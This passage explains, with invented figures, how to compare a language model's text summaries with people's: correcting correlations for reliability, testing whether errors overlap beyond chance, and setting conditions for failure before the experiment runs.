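The second result is how closely a model's choices match people's. For each statement, the experimenter calculates the share of people who kept it and the share of the model's repeated summaries that kept it, then calculates the correlation between these shares across all the statements. Suppose the correlation is 0.48 for the people without a time limit.

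This figure is hard to interpret by itself, because people disagree with one another, as the astrophysicists in the salience study did. Psychologists deal with this by estimating each side's reliability, which is the correlation to expect between two separate measurements of the same kind. They then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people × reliability of model)

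To estimate the reliability of the people, the experimenter divides the six who summarised each version into two groups of three and compares the groups' choices. Suppose these correlate at 0.43. Six people are more reliable than three, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the full group as

2 × 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) ≈ 0.60

The model's repeated summaries are much more alike, with a reliability of 0.90. The corrected correlation is therefore

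0.48 / √(0.60 × 0.90) = 0.48 / 0.735 ≈ 0.65

With these reliabilities, we would expect even a model with exactly the group's priorities to reach only 0.735, so the original figure of 0.48 understated the agreement. TextRank needs the same correction. It always makes the same choices, so its reliability is 1, and an observed correlation of 0.31 becomes 0.31 / √0.60, or 0.40. On these invented figures, the model is closer to people than a vocabulary-counting program is, but its priorities still differ noticeably from theirs.

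The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. If the people's reliability had been only 0.25, the same calculation would have given 0.48 / √(0.25 × 0.90), or 1.01. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the sensible response would be to recruit more people.

It also treats every disagreement between people as noise. If accountants and engineers keep different parts of the report on the accounting program, each group may have good reasons. The experimenter should then compare the model with each group separately and tell it which group the summary is for.

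### Comparing mistakes

The third result is whether the model makes errors on the same texts as people. Suppose most people get the main point wrong in 12 of the 60 original texts and the model gets it wrong in 6. If the errors were unrelated, they would overlap in about one text (12 × 6 / 60 = 1.2). An overlap of five or more would happen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

Making errors on the same texts as people would not be enough to call the model's errors human-like, because some texts are hard for any reader. The experimenter also has to compare the wrong answers. If people misread the report as a warning about the current program and the model makes the same mistake, the case for a shared way of reading becomes stronger. A different mistake, such as stating that the company has gone bankrupt, would show only that the text is difficult for both.

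Human errors must also be stable enough for a model to match. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and models on everyday reasoning, asking, for example, where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. To check whether people's wrong answers were more than slips, the researchers tested another 70 people and then repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Their answers were moderately consistent, though this varied with the type of question. In the summarising experiment, some participants should likewise return to texts they misread, because a model cannot be expected to reproduce a mistake that the same person would not repeat.

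### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Someone who sees the results first can usually find a reading that suits their side. The experimenter should therefore publish the conditions for failure before collecting any summaries. For this design they might be:

- The claim that the model relies only on shortcuts fails if its summaries respond to the important edits about as often as people's do, and it cannot guess the main points when the crucial sentences are missing.
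- The claim that it comprehends the texts fails if the important edits change its summaries no more often than the harmless ones.
- The claim that its comprehension is human-like fails if its errors overlap with people's no more than chance predicts, or if it gives different wrong answers on the same texts.
- The claim that it has human-like intuition fails if its performance collapses without step-by-step reasoning, or if its errors resemble those of the people with unlimited time more than those of the people with four minutes.

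The last condition requires the two groups of people to make different mistakes. If four minutes is plenty, their errors will look alike and the experiment cannot test for intuition. A small trial with a few dozen people would reveal this in time to shorten the limit before the main experiment.
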